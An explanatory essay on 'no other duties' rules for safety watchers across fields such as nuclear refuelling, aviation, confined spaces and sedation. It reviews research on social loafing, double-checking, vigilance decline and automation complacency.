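Deep sedation can require one more person in the room than moderate sedation. A doctor and a nurse may be enough for moderate sedation, because the nurse can pass an instrument between checks. The nurse can't interrupt monitoring to do that during deep sedation, so the doctor needs another assistant.

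Patients can drift from moderate into deep sedation without anyone intending it. The person monitoring them has to notice the drift to know that the side task must stop, but the side task makes the drift harder to notice. A graded ban is more dependable when something other than that person's observation triggers the stricter grade, such as an alarm on the patient's breathing or a rule that the stricter grade applies after every extra dose.

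### Bans tied to a phase

On 11 September 1974, the pilots of Eastern Air Lines Flight 212 chatted about politics and used cars while descending toward Charlotte, North Carolina, in patchy fog. They lost track of their altitude and crashed about three miles short of the runway. More than 70 of the 82 people on board died. Investigators blamed poor cockpit discipline.

More than six years later, in January 1981, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued what pilots call the sterile cockpit rule. The FAA's *Elimination of Duties and Activities of Flight Crewmembers* (1981) banned non-essential duties and activities during critical phases of flight because they can distract the crew. The rule was still in the eCFR, under *Flight crewmember duties*, on 7 August 2026.

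The rule has two main prohibitions. First, the airline may not assign, and the crew may not perform, any duties except those "required for the safe operation of the aircraft". The Code of Federal Regulations' *Flight crewmember duties* (2024) lists examples of prohibited duties, including calls to order galley supplies, announcements about the sights below and payroll forms. Second, the crew may not engage in meals, non-essential conversation or unrelated reading, whether or not anyone assigned them, and the captain may not permit these activities (FAA, 2022).

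The Charlotte crew's discussion of used cars would have broken the prohibition on activities. A rule that only stopped airlines from assigning paperwork would not have covered it, because nobody had asked the crew to discuss cars. This is a good argument for covering self-chosen distractions in any no-other-duties rule, which the shipyard and crane texts don't expressly do.

The critical phases are taxi, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. Altitude makes a good boundary because both pilots can read it from an instrument instead of judging whether the flight has become demanding. Without the exception for cruise, a short flight at 8,000 feet would count as critical from start to finish.

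The sterile cockpit rule removes unrelated work from people already on board, so the airline doesn't need to hire anyone to comply. It doesn't create a dedicated oversight role, since both pilots have plenty to do during an approach besides watching. The galley order is delayed only briefly, because a jet usually lands about ten minutes after it descends through 10,000 feet.

### The rules compared

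| Step | Who watches | What the rule forbids | For how long | Licence needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loading reactor fuel | Senior operator | Total: any other duty | While a core alteration is under way | Yes, from the NRC |
| Crane work near a power line | Dedicated spotter | Total: any other responsibility | While serving as spotter | No, but the spotter must meet signal-person standards |
| Shipyard hot work | Fire watch | Total: any other assigned duty | Until the hot work ends | No, the employer trains them |
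| Work on open track | Watchman/lookout | Total: any other duty | Until everyone is clear of the track | No, the employer trains and designates them in writing |
| Entry into a confined space | Attendant | Interference: duties that might disturb the watch | Throughout the entry | No, the employer trains them |
| Work near a roof edge | Safety monitor | Interference: duties that could take attention away | While workers depend on the monitor | No, but they must be able to recognise fall hazards |
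| Navigation at sea | Lookout | Interference, plus a fixed ban on steering | The whole watch, though an officer may be sole lookout by day | A seafarer's certificate on most large ships |
| Moderate sedation | Monitoring clinician | Graded: all but minor, interruptible tasks | Throughout sedation | Usually a professional licence |
| Deep sedation | Monitoring clinician | Graded: any other responsibility | While sedation is deep | Usually a professional licence |
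| Critical phases of an airline flight | Pilots, who are also flying | Phase: anything not needed for safe operation | Until the phase ends | Yes |

Most of the total bans apply to people who don't need a government licence. NASA's *Watchman / Lookout* (2025) notes that railway lookouts must be trained and demonstrate proficiency every year, a modest requirement compared with the years of preparation for a reactor licence. Undivided attention is easier to demand when the employer can train another watcher fairly quickly. The nuclear rule is unusual because it combines a total ban with a scarce, expensive qualification.

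### Four hard cases

A radio call may be part of the watch or a distraction from it, and the watcher can't tell which until someone speaks. The phase ban handles this best because it allows or forbids calls by subject. Pilots talk to air traffic control throughout an approach but leave calls about catering until later.

This adds no staff when the phase is short. But a track gang may work all day, and the dispatcher can't wait until evening for an answer. Someone other than the lookout, normally the person in charge, then has to carry the gang's radio and therefore can't also keep lookout.

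A total ban works if the radio carries only calls about the watch. US crane rules define a "dedicated channel" as a line the employer assigns to a single signal person and crane, or to a coordinated group. Listening to the crane operator is then part of the signal person's job, and nobody else is on the line. But radios can fail without warning, for example when a battery goes flat, so the Federal Railroad Administration doesn't accept a radio or phone alone as a lookout's means of giving an audible warning.

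Keeping some kinds of log helps the watcher. A clinician who writes down a patient's blood pressure every few minutes has to look at it first, and will notice a slow decline more easily from a row of figures. An attendant who notes each person entering a tank knows how many must come out. Filling in payroll forms doesn't help the watcher in this way, even if it takes no longer.

An interference ban is a sensible rule for logs because it allows a short entry that supports the watch, forbids one that disturbs it, and doesn't require a second person. The railway lookout is the exception, because a train at 80 miles an hour comes about 360 metres closer if the lookout looks down for ten seconds. If the gang needs a record, someone else should write it, and in most gangs the person in charge already handles the paperwork.

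**Watching two confined spaces at once.** All four kinds share the weakness that a rule can ban all unrelated work and still let an employer give one person too much of the same work. An attendant's duty is to watch tanks, so watching a second tank doesn't count as an *other* duty.

OSHA lets one attendant monitor several confined spaces, within limits. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Permit-required confined spaces* (2018) defines an attendant as someone stationed outside "one or more permit spaces". The attendant must be able to do the job effectively for each space, and the employer must plan for an emergency in one that might distract the attendant from the others. Employers seem to have wanted to go further, because OSHA's *Letters of Interpretation* lists a 2014 letter on centralised monitoring of such spaces.

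Sharing an attendant between two tanks requires one fewer person, but when a worker collapses in one tank, the other effectively loses its attendant. The safest plan is to order everyone out of both tanks at the first sign of trouble in either. A false alarm then wastes some working time, but the plan doesn't depend on one person handling two emergencies, which could easily happen together if the tanks share a gas source.

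The shipyard rule handles this case best because, besides banning all other duties, it lets a fire watch cover several areas only with "a clear view of and immediate access to" all of them. An inspector can check this before work starts by standing where the fire watch will stand. Whether an attendant can protect two crews "effectively" may not become clear until one of the crews needs rescuing. However, the shipyard test requires another watcher whenever a wall blocks the view or access.

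The railway rule also limits the area one lookout can cover, since every worker must be able to receive the warning. Inspectors from the Federal Railroad Administration found a gang working with noisy machines along almost a mile of track, with a lookout at each end. The lookouts may have had no other duties, but the agency judged that they could not warn everyone in between. It recommended using flagmen to hold trains out of the area, so that the gang's safety would not depend on hearing a warning.

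A spotter watching two cranes would have a similar problem. *Use a Dedicated Spotter*, safety guidance from the Californian utility PG&E, tells operators to make sure their spotter isn't "doing double duty".

**Helping a colleague who is hurt.** Many people who wouldn't sweep a floor while on watch would still run to an injured friend. In a confined space this can be fatal, because whatever harmed the first worker may also harm the rescuer. The attendant is meant to help from outside, for example by cranking a winch attached to the victim's harness.

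In answer to a June 2000 question, OSHA (2000) said that a trained attendant could join the rescue service once a rescue had begun, provided the attendant stayed outside and took on nothing that might interfere with monitoring and protecting *all* the people in the space. An attendant winching out one unconscious worker while two more are still inside would struggle to meet that condition, so the employer needs either a second person or a plan that gets the other two out first.

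Under a total ban on other duties, whether a watcher may help an injured worker depends on whether the watcher can end the danger first. A fire watch has written authority to stop the hot work. Once the torch is off, the ban no longer applies, and the fire watch can help an injured welder as long as someone else watches for smouldering material. A spotter can tell the crane operator to move the load away from the power line and then run to help, without needing a replacement.

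A railway lookout can't end the danger by stopping the gang's work, because trains keep coming. If a worker breaks a leg on the rails, the track isn't clear, so under the agency's reading the lookout must keep watching while others move the worker. This is harsh but right, because the injured worker and the rescuers are the people least able to get out of the way. A crew of two has nobody else to move an injured worker, so it needs a third person or a line closed to trains.

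## Why one named person, and what that person must be able to do

Most of the rules described so far make one person responsible for keeping watch, even on jobs where the employer could afford two. Regulators rarely explain why, but the argument for a single named overseer has roughly four steps.

1. When several people share a watch, each can rely on the others and look less carefully.
2. A person who alone is named for the watch has nobody to rely on.
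3. A licence lets a regulator test that person's competence beforehand. It also makes the duty personal, because the holder can lose it.
4. Presence and stop authority let the person act on what he or she notices.

### When two people share a watch

People often put less effort into a task when they do it with others, which psychologists call social loafing. In a group, volunteers pull less hard on a rope and clap more quietly. People also keep watch less well in groups. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka cites an experiment in which people looking for brief flashes on a screen made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

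Without loafing, a second watcher should help a lot. If two people each notice 70% of faults and miss faults independently, both miss only 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, so the pair catches 91%. This example comes from *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024). Loafing would have to cut each person's detection rate to about 45% to cancel the gain, since 0.55 × 0.55 is about 0.3.

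When watchers are good, a much smaller drop in each one's performance cancels the benefit of having two. If one person working alone catches 99% of faults, a pair does no better once sharing the job has cut each partner's rate to 90%. A dedicated role is meant to ensure that the first watcher is competent and attentive, which is when the benefit of adding a second is easiest to lose.

*Automation bias and errors* (Skitka et al., 2000) compared crews with individuals and found no difference. The NASA report describes what appears to be the same experiment. On a flight simulator, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, following a moving target with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. An automated aid announced most events that needed a response, but it failed to announce six of them, and six times it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted. The students knew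 that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. On average, they missed 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Pairs did no better than individuals on either measure.

However, the co-pilots also had to work through 75 multiplication problems, which stood in for navigation and radio work. A no-other-duties rule would forbid this arrangement. The experiment suggests that adding a busy colleague may achieve nothing, but it provides little evidence about adding a dedicated one.

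Later experiments measured effort directly. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, asked 36 people to run a simulated chemical plant, where they could verify each of 144 automated decisions by opening the raw data. People who were solely responsible fully checked 112 decisions on average, compared with 85 for those who believed that a partner was checking too. As the session went on, people working alone checked slightly more, while those who believed they had a partner checked slightly less.

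Each pair checked 125 decisions, counting any that at least one member checked, which was 13 more than a person working alone checked. The difference was not statistically significant, but the experiment had so few participants that it could easily have missed a real gain of that size. The automation never failed, so the experiment measured how diligently people checked, not how many faults they caught.

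Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) added automation failures to the monitoring task. People who shared the task found 25% fewer failures than people working alone, and the pair's combined result was no better than one person's. But when partners expected feedback on their individual performance, they monitored about as well as people working alone, and the pair did better than one person. Manzey, Boehme and Schoebel (2013), in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring*, also found that people loafed less when they expected someone to track their individual monitoring.

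This weakens the case for having only one overseer. People in the feedback groups still had a partner, so the problem came less from the number of people than from nobody being able to tell which of them had looked. An employer could keep two watchers and hold each accountable separately. The experiments support naming people more strongly than they support naming only one. In the worst results, adding a second watcher didn't improve detection, but it didn't make it significantly worse.

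A person working alone can still rely on the machine. In another of the experiments in Skitka's report, people who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map missed more events and followed more wrong instructions. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that computer systems can erode accountability by weakening the user's sense of responsibility.

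Appointing someone may not be enough to make them feel accountable. In a test of airline pilots reported in *Automation Bias* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1998), telling them they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, though conscientious pilots may simply be more likely to say they feel accountable.

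### Checks made one after another

Two people can also look in turn. In Cymek's 2024 experiments, people searched 320 blurred images for a rare letter E, a task standing in for a radiologist's search for tumours. In the first experiment, the second searcher could not see what the first had marked. Solo searchers found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected from two independent solo searchers combined. People did not measurably reduce their effort when working in pairs. However, pairs raised more false alarms, 3.0 per pair against 1.6 per solo searcher.

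In the second experiment, the second searcher saw marks supposedly made by a very reliable partner. Second searchers now spent less time on each image than first searchers (7.0 seconds compared with 8.9), but pairs still found far more targets than individuals. Cymek suggests that loafing may have been milder here than in the simulated chemical plant because the searchers had no competing tasks. If so, banning other duties would protect the second watcher's effort as well as the first's.

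Hospitals have used double checks for decades, with less encouraging results. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2020), observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a second nurse to check 3,563 of those doses. Only 36 of those checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases, one nurse shared information that might influence the other, for example by announcing the dose before the colleague had worked it out.

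Where the hospital required a double check, double-checking was not significantly associated with fewer errors. The odds ratio was 0.89, where 1 means no difference, with an uncertainty range of 0.65 to 1.21, so the data are consistent with either a useful reduction in errors or a small increase. Thirty-six independent checks are too few to show whether independent checking works. The study mostly shows that staff can follow a double-checking rule almost every time while hardly ever checking independently, which is what makes the second person useful.

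Errors were less likely when nurses double-checked a dose without being required to (odds ratio 0.71). Nurses may check more carefully when they choose to do it. It is also possible that careful nurses both check more and make fewer mistakes.

The wider evidence is thin. Koyama and colleagues (2019), in *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors*, reviewed 13 studies and rated three as good quality. One of the three linked double-checking to fewer errors, another found no link, and the third measured only whether staff complied. In *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn't Dissuade Providers From Using Them Judiciously*, the Institute for Safe Medication Practices agreed that good studies are lacking but defended selective use of independent checks.

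Selective use makes sense because double checks take a lot of time. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 doses with double checks and 2.98 with single checks. Westbrook and colleagues timed the average double check at 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses. Together, these figures give about 124 hours of checking for each error avoided, though this is a rough estimate because the data come from different hospitals. That much time may be justified for a drug that kills at ten times the dose, but is hardly justified for a vitamin.

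Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, reviewed 14 studies. Ten examined what affects whether nurses carry out the check as required, and four examined ways to improve compliance. Obstacles included interruptions, heavy workloads and the lack of a free colleague. They also note that a junior nurse may hesitate to question what a senior one has prepared. This is a good argument for giving an overseer rank as well as a position from which to watch, since a second person who notices an error but says nothing does not prevent it.

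### What a single overseer can't guard against

A lone overseer is a single point of failure. That person may faint, misread a gauge or intend harm, and the job provides the access and trust to do it. The two-person rule mainly guards against deliberate harm. Suppose that one authorised person in 1,000 would misuse a weapon. If two unconnected authorised people must both take part, the chance that both are willing is one in a million. The real risk is higher because the two can collude, or one can deceive or threaten the other.

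The second person has to understand the task, because a guard who can't tell a routine test from the first stage of arming a weapon provides very little protection. US military rules therefore require each member of a two-person team at a nuclear weapon to be able to detect an incorrect or unauthorised procedure.

How much the second person must understand depends on their task. In March 2015 the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 locked the captain out of the cockpit and flew the aircraft into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board. European regulators quickly recommended that airlines keep two authorised people in the cockpit at all times, so a flight attendant would enter whenever a pilot left. The attendant couldn't fly the aircraft but could open the door. In 2016 the regulators allowed airlines to drop the practice once the airlines had assessed their own risks, and several later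 did.

| Threat | Arrangement that answers it | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Each watcher leaves the looking to the other | One named overseer, or two with individual feedback | Reliance on the machine |
| An honest slip in a single action | Independent check | The first person announces the answer |
| The overseer collapses | Someone in view who can halt the work and call for help | An overseer who is present but distracted |
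| Deliberate misuse | Two-person rule | Collusion, or a partner who doesn't understand the task |

These arrangements work best together when the second person does a different job or sees something different. The supervisor on a refuelling deck and the licensed operator in the control room can't easily leave the watching to each other, because neither can see what the other sees. Airlines combine the arrangements differently. Both pilots monitor the flight, and the captain has the final say.

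Adding more people to the same watch can eventually make it less reliable. Cymek and colleagues recount that the political scientist Scott Sagan considered in 2004 what would happen if each new person lowered individual reliability by about 15%. Teams of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger teams would do worse.

### The person in charge of an oil transfer

A terminal loads oil onto a barge by pumping it through a hose into one tank after another. If a tank fills before anyone stops the flow, oil spills onto the deck and into the harbour. US Coast Guard rules (33 CFR Parts 154 to 156) therefore require one person in charge for the vessel and another for the terminal.

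**Qualifications.** On a tank barge or tanker, the person in charge generally needs a Coast Guard endorsement as a tankerman. Candidates must have taken part in at least ten supervised transfers, including five loadings and five discharges. The terminal operator trains and certifies the terminal's person in charge, who needs at least 48 hours of transfer experience but no Coast Guard endorsement.

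The credential matters beyond the training it represents because the Coast Guard can suspend or revoke it. A tankerman whose employer wants to skip an inspection could lose the credential by agreeing, and so has a respectable reason to refuse. The terminal's person in charge has less protection, because the employer who wants the barge loaded also certified them.

The vessel's operator may designate the person in charge of an oil transfer by name or only by position in the crew, such as "chief mate", but the person's name appears on the declaration of inspection. This is a checklist that both people in charge sign after inspecting their own side. Nobody may transfer oil until both have signed. They must also confer beforehand to agree on the pumping rate, the critical stages and how to shut down.

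Both persons in charge must stay in the immediate vicinity and be immediately available to the crew. Nobody may connect or disconnect a hose, or top off a tank, unless the person in charge supervises it. The rule doesn't generally ban other duties, so it is looser in this respect than the one for loading nuclear fuel. For example, a tankerman may personally open valves and measure the tanks.

During a transfer, nobody may be in charge of two vessels at once, or of both the vessel and the terminal, without permission from the Captain of the Port, the Coast Guard officer responsible for the harbour. Two barges could both need topping off in the same minute, and a person in charge of both the vessel and the terminal would have no one to confer with at the conference. Employers can give a confined-space attendant several tanks to watch, but here exceptions are left to an outside official, who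 gains nothing if the work finishes early.

**Power to stop.** During loading, the pumps belong to the terminal, but the tank that may overflow is on the barge. The terminal must give the barge's person in charge a way to stop the flow from their usual station. This can be a direct linkage or a voice line to someone at the terminal who can stop the flow. The flow must stop within 30 seconds at terminals that first transferred oil in or after November 1980, and within 60 seconds at older ones.

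Even a good shut-off system takes time to stop the flow. Suppose oil arrives at 5,000 barrels an hour and the last tank has room for 100 more, so it will be full in 72 seconds. If the oil keeps flowing at full rate until a 60-second shut-off is complete, the tankerman has 12 seconds to notice the problem and act. A 30-second shut-off leaves 42 seconds. If the terminal first slows the pumps to 1,000 barrels an hour, the tank takes six minutes to fill, and the tankerman has five minutes to act even with the slower shut-off. The tankerman's control therefore depends as much on agreeing on the pumping rate beforehand as on having an emergency button.

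### Who takes the blame

When a form names one person, everyone also knows whom to blame. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, responsibility often falls on a person who had little control over it. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame and protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

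One of Elish's cases is the accident at Three Mile Island. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the system had sent the signal to close it. The operators believed the valve was shut and cut back the emergency cooling water while the reactor was losing coolant. They did make mistakes, but they were acting on information that other people had chosen to give them. Elish also discusses Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots had to take over in a confusing situation.

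The usual reply is that the person responsible must have matching authority, information and time. The tankerman arguably has all three, at least when pumping is slow, because he or she can refuse to sign, measure the tanks and stop the flow before they overflow. If any one of the three is missing, the appointment is mostly a way to decide in advance whom to blame. If a terminal insisted on pumping at 5,000 barrels an hour into that last tank with a 60-second shut-off, even a more conscientious tankerman would have only 12 seconds to act.

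The reply also gives duties to people who aren't named on the form. *Perspectives on Human Error* places pilots, nurses and similar workers at the "sharp end" of a system, and managers, regulators and technology suppliers at the "blunt end", which controls the workers' resources and constraints. The tankerman didn't write the shift schedule or buy the shut-off valve. An investigation that looks only at the person who signed leaves the same schedule and valve in place for the next transfer.

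Matching the three doesn't fully answer Elish, because the visibility that discourages loafing also makes a person easy to blame. Cymek's participants expected feedback on their performance, not punishment, and that was enough to restore their effort. So an employer can record who was watching and go over missed signals with them without threatening anyone's job. But the employer doesn't control what prosecutors do after a death. Prosecutors charged the safety driver in the 2018 Tempe crash, not the company.

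Anyone asked to take such a post should therefore be able to check beforehand whether it comes with enough authority, information and time, and be free to turn it down. The declaration of inspection gives the tankerman part of that protection, since the oil can't flow without a signature and the tankerman may not sign before inspecting.

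## How well undivided attention works

The case for a no-other-duties rule rests on four premises: a second task makes a watcher miss things, a watcher without one notices errors in time to stop them, the dangerous step is short enough for the watcher to stay attentive throughout, and its short length limits how long the employer must pay for the extra person.

Psychologists have tested versions of the first three since the 1940s, mostly on volunteers at screens and sometimes on nurses giving medication. Refuelling supervisors do different work, so applying the results to them takes some judgement.

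### Interrupted nurses

Nurses on a drug round are a useful test case because colleagues interrupt them often and observers can count their errors. Westbrook and colleagues observed 98 nurses on six wards of two Sydney teaching hospitals and compared what they saw with the patients' charts (*Association of interruptions with an increased risk and severity of medication administration errors*, 2010). Each interruption was associated with about 13% more clinical errors, such as giving the wrong dose.

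A hospital that prevented every interruption would still have most of its errors. A Macquarie University summary of the study gives a rate of about 30 clinical errors per 100 doses when nobody interrupted the nurse, and one interruption would raise that to about 34. The study was also observational, and a badly run ward may cause both more interruptions and more errors.

A simulation avoids that problem because the researchers decide when to interrupt. In *Mitigating errors caused by interruptions during medication verification and administration*, nurses worked in a mock chemotherapy clinic, and significantly more of them made errors when interrupted. The researchers then developed countermeasures with the people who would use them. With the countermeasures, the number of interrupted nurses who made errors when checking the volume of drug in a syringe fell from 16 of 18 to 11 of 19. For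 the volume programmed into a pump, it fell from 17 of 18 to 11 of 19. The countermeasures helped, but more than half of the interrupted nurses still made errors, which is an argument for preventing interruptions.

Hospitals have tried to protect staff from interruptions while they handle medication by giving them vests that tell other people to stay away. Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Effectiveness of a 'Do not interrupt' bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*, randomly assigned four of eight wards in an Adelaide hospital to a package of measures that included a vest. Interruptions unrelated to the medication fell by a statistically significant amount. But Patient Safety Learning, in its summary of the trial, *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' bundled intervention to reduce interruptions*, cautions that hospitals should weigh the size of the fall, and its likely effect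 on errors, against what other measures could achieve.

A larger French trial measured the errors themselves (Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues, 2021, *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors*). It compared 14 hospital units whose nurses wore vests with 15 that worked as usual. Nurses made errors in 7.1% of doses in the vest units and 6.2% in the others, a difference that chance could explain. Nurses were interrupted during 15% of doses in the vest units and 21% in the others, though the researchers concluded that the vest had not reduced interruptions either. They also found no association between interruptions and errors, which is hard to reconcile with the Sydney result.

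Berdot and colleagues designed the trial to detect a 45% drop in errors, so it could have missed a modest benefit. The most common error was giving a drug in the wrong form. Some of those errors may have occurred because the right form was not in the cupboard, in which case better concentration would not have prevented them.

Hospitals can cut interruptions sharply. *Assessing the Effectiveness of Interventions Implemented by Nurses*, a review of hospital trials, includes one in which a combination of measures reduced them from about 17 per drug round to 9, which is still far from undivided attention.

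These trials are fairly weak evidence against a no-other-duties rule. The vest is meant to stop colleagues and visitors from interrupting the nurse, but it doesn't take any work away, and the nurse is carrying out the task rather than watching someone else do it. The trials do show that announcing protected time is much easier than providing it. An employer who gives a refuelling supervisor a special jacket but leaves the supervisor's phone switched on has likewise announced protected time without providing it.

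### Watching a machine with and without other work

The most direct test of the rule used a flight simulator. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people track a target by hand, manage the fuel and monitor the aircraft's systems over four half-hour sessions. An automated routine caught most or some of the system malfunctions, and the participants had to catch the rest.

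For some people, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for others the share switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse than the others at detecting its failures. They had apparently come to rely on it, even when it consistently caught few malfunctions. The researchers described this as the first empirical evidence of how complacency affects performance.

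The complacency disappeared when monitoring was the only task. People detected failures very efficiently, whether the routine's reliability was constant or varied. The complacency therefore seems to have come from competition for attention. People with three tasks neglected the one that a machine was already doing, which is a reasonable use of limited attention as long as the machine works.

This is good evidence for the first premise and some evidence for the second. However, the automation failed repeatedly in every session, so people who only watched had regular reminders of why they were there, which most real overseers don't get.

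*Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (1996), by Molloy and Parasuraman, tested how well people monitor automation that fails only once in a 30-minute session, either early or late. Some people watched a simple display and had no other task. Others watched a complex display, either as their only task or alongside other flight tasks.

| What people did | Detection in the last 10 minutes, compared with the first 10 |
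|---|---|
| Watched a simple display, with no other task | Fewer people noticed the failure |
| Watched a complex display, with no other task | About the same |
| Watched a complex display and did other tasks | Fewer people noticed the failure |

Attention lasted through the half-hour only for people who had a single task and a display with plenty to look at. With the simple display, undivided attention faded much as divided attention did.

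A refuelling deck is closer to the complex display, because the supervisor can follow a moving bridge, a load gauge, a list of serial numbers and several people's voices. Someone who watches a single status light for hours is closer to the simple display, and a ban on other duties will help them less. The watch in the experiment lasted only half an hour, so the results can't show how long the advantage of a complex display would last.

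The evidence is against replacing the rule with better training. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of this research, concludes that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it. Training and instructions also do not prevent automation bias, which is the tendency to follow an automated aid's wrong advice or to overlook problems it fails to report.

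### How detection falls over a long watch

In 1943, Norman Mackworth began studying why British airmen were missing German submarines on their radar screens, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. He simulated the job in the laboratory with a blank clock face whose pointer moved in small, regular steps. For two hours, volunteers watched for an occasional double step and pressed a key when they saw one. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

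Most of the decline therefore came early, and performance then levelled off at a lower but still useful standard. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reviews about 75 years of later research. The decline has appeared in visual and auditory tasks, and even in jumping spiders.

Researchers still disagree about what declines. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide whether they have seen something, separates two possibilities. The watcher may lose sensitivity, becoming worse at telling a signal from the background, or may see as well as before but want more evidence before reporting anything.

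Sensitivity, written d′, is z(H) − z(F). H is the share of signals the watcher reports, F is the share of non-signals the watcher reports by mistake, and z converts each share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. The following figures are invented, but the detection rates are close to Mackworth's.

| | Signals reported | False alarms | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the watch | 84% | 2% | 3.0 |
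| Later, if the watcher has become more reluctant to report | 72% | 0.7% | 3.0 |
| Later, if the watcher has become less sensitive | 72% | 2% | 2.6 |

The watcher misses the same number of signals in both of the later cases, so only the false alarms distinguish them. In 500 non-signals, the watcher raises ten false alarms in one case and three or four in the other. Many experiments produce too few false alarms to tell the two cases apart.

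Klein and Feltmate describe a pooled analysis of 42 studies from 1980 to 1992 that found a loss of sensitivity in the great majority of 138 experimental conditions. Later critics argued that growing reluctance to report a signal can look like lost sensitivity when people already make hardly any false alarms. Klein and Feltmate accept that this happens but think it goes too far to dismiss the loss altogether. They also describe a third possibility, that people stop attending for a while. When researchers reanalysed one large data set with a method that allowed for such lapses, they found evidence for lapses instead of lost sensitivity.

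The right response depends on whether a supervisor has become reluctant to stop work or has stopped paying attention. A reluctant supervisor may notice an odd load reading but let the lift continue because the last three odd readings meant nothing. Rest may not help, but a manager who never complains about unnecessary stops might. A supervisor who has stopped paying attention needs a break or a task that makes it hard to look away.

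### Errors that almost never happen

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they have just started looking. Researchers call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe and colleagues tested it in 2005 by changing how often a target appeared in a visual search. According to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7% of targets when half of the searches contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A likely reason is that people learn to give up sooner, because a quick "nothing there" is nearly always right when 99 images in 100 are empty.

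The effect extends beyond student volunteers. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of it in trained radiologists and US airport screeners, and notes that drivers are less likely to spot hazards when hazards are rare.

In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (2026), Dewis, Hout and colleagues offer a different explanation. They tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered as they searched for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials, and concluded that mind wandering accounts for most of the missed rare targets. If they are right, rare errors and long watches are partly the same problem, because both let the mind wander. But even a 10% rate is much higher than is typical in a safety-critical job.

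Suppose that one fuel move in 5,000 goes wrong in a way that a supervisor could see, and that a supervisor watches 400 moves in each outage. A visible error would then occur about once every twelve or thirteen outages, or almost nineteen years if outages are eighteen months apart. No laboratory can reproduce that, and extending Wolfe's results so far would be guesswork. Still, people are unlikely to get better at noticing errors as those errors become rarer.

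A supervisor of a fuel move has one advantage over a searcher, who decides when to stop looking at an image and move on. The supervisor has to stay until the move is finished, although their attention can still lapse before then.

### What automation leaves people to do

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) combined several of these problems in an argument about industrial plants. Designers automate a process because they regard the human operator as unreliable. They then leave the operator with whatever they couldn't automate, which usually includes watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

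People are bad at watching for rare problems. Citing Mackworth's work, Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person can't keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. She called monitoring for unlikely abnormalities "humanly impossible" and said an automatic alarm should do it. But someone then has to notice when the alarm fails, and an operator whose alarm has worked for years won't be checking it.

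Taking over is also difficult because manual skills fade without use, so a formerly expert operator may be clumsy when needed. The situation is likely to be unusual, since the automation has just failed to handle it, and the operator may not know how the plant has been running. Operators who controlled plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over quickly from an automatic system doesn't have that time.

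The half-hour limit is too strong as a general claim. Mackworth's volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals in their second hour, and people whose only task was to monitor a complex display showed no decline within their half-hour. The word "impossible" fits a job in which missing one signal in four is unacceptable, such as when one person is the only protection against a disaster. It fits a refuelling supervisor less well, because the supervisor has a colleague at the neutron counters and a crew who can also stop the work.

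Bainbridge's account of how much time operators have to respond is useful for deciding where human oversight can work at all. If a process can safely be left alone for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening, a person can shut it down. If it can fail within seconds and without warning, it needs a reliable automatic response. If no such response is possible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she wrote, nobody should build the process. When the time available is between seconds and several minutes, operators may be able to gain some time by practising responses until they are automatic, which requires frequent sessions on a realistic simulator.

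So the second premise, that the overseer notices an error in time, depends as much on the process as on the person. A refuelling supervisor who has followed every move already knows what the crew is doing, so the premise holds for errors that are visible before a lift, but not for a dropped assembly.

*The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* looked at case studies from three fields and found that systems had become faster and more reliable since 1983, but that the ironies remained. Greater reliability may even make watching harder, because failures are rarer.

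### The idle watcher, and how to keep one alert

That leaves the worry that a supervisor with a little paperwork might stay more alert than one with nothing else to do.

Whether this is right depends partly on why attention declines, and psychologists have two main kinds of theory. *An examination of sustained attention during complex multitasking scenarios* describes overload theories, in which watching is stressful and demanding and people run short of mental resources, so paperwork would make things worse. In underload theories, watching is too dull to keep people's attention, so a little extra activity could help. Klein and Feltmate expect no single explanation to prevail, because each seems partly true and several can operate at once.

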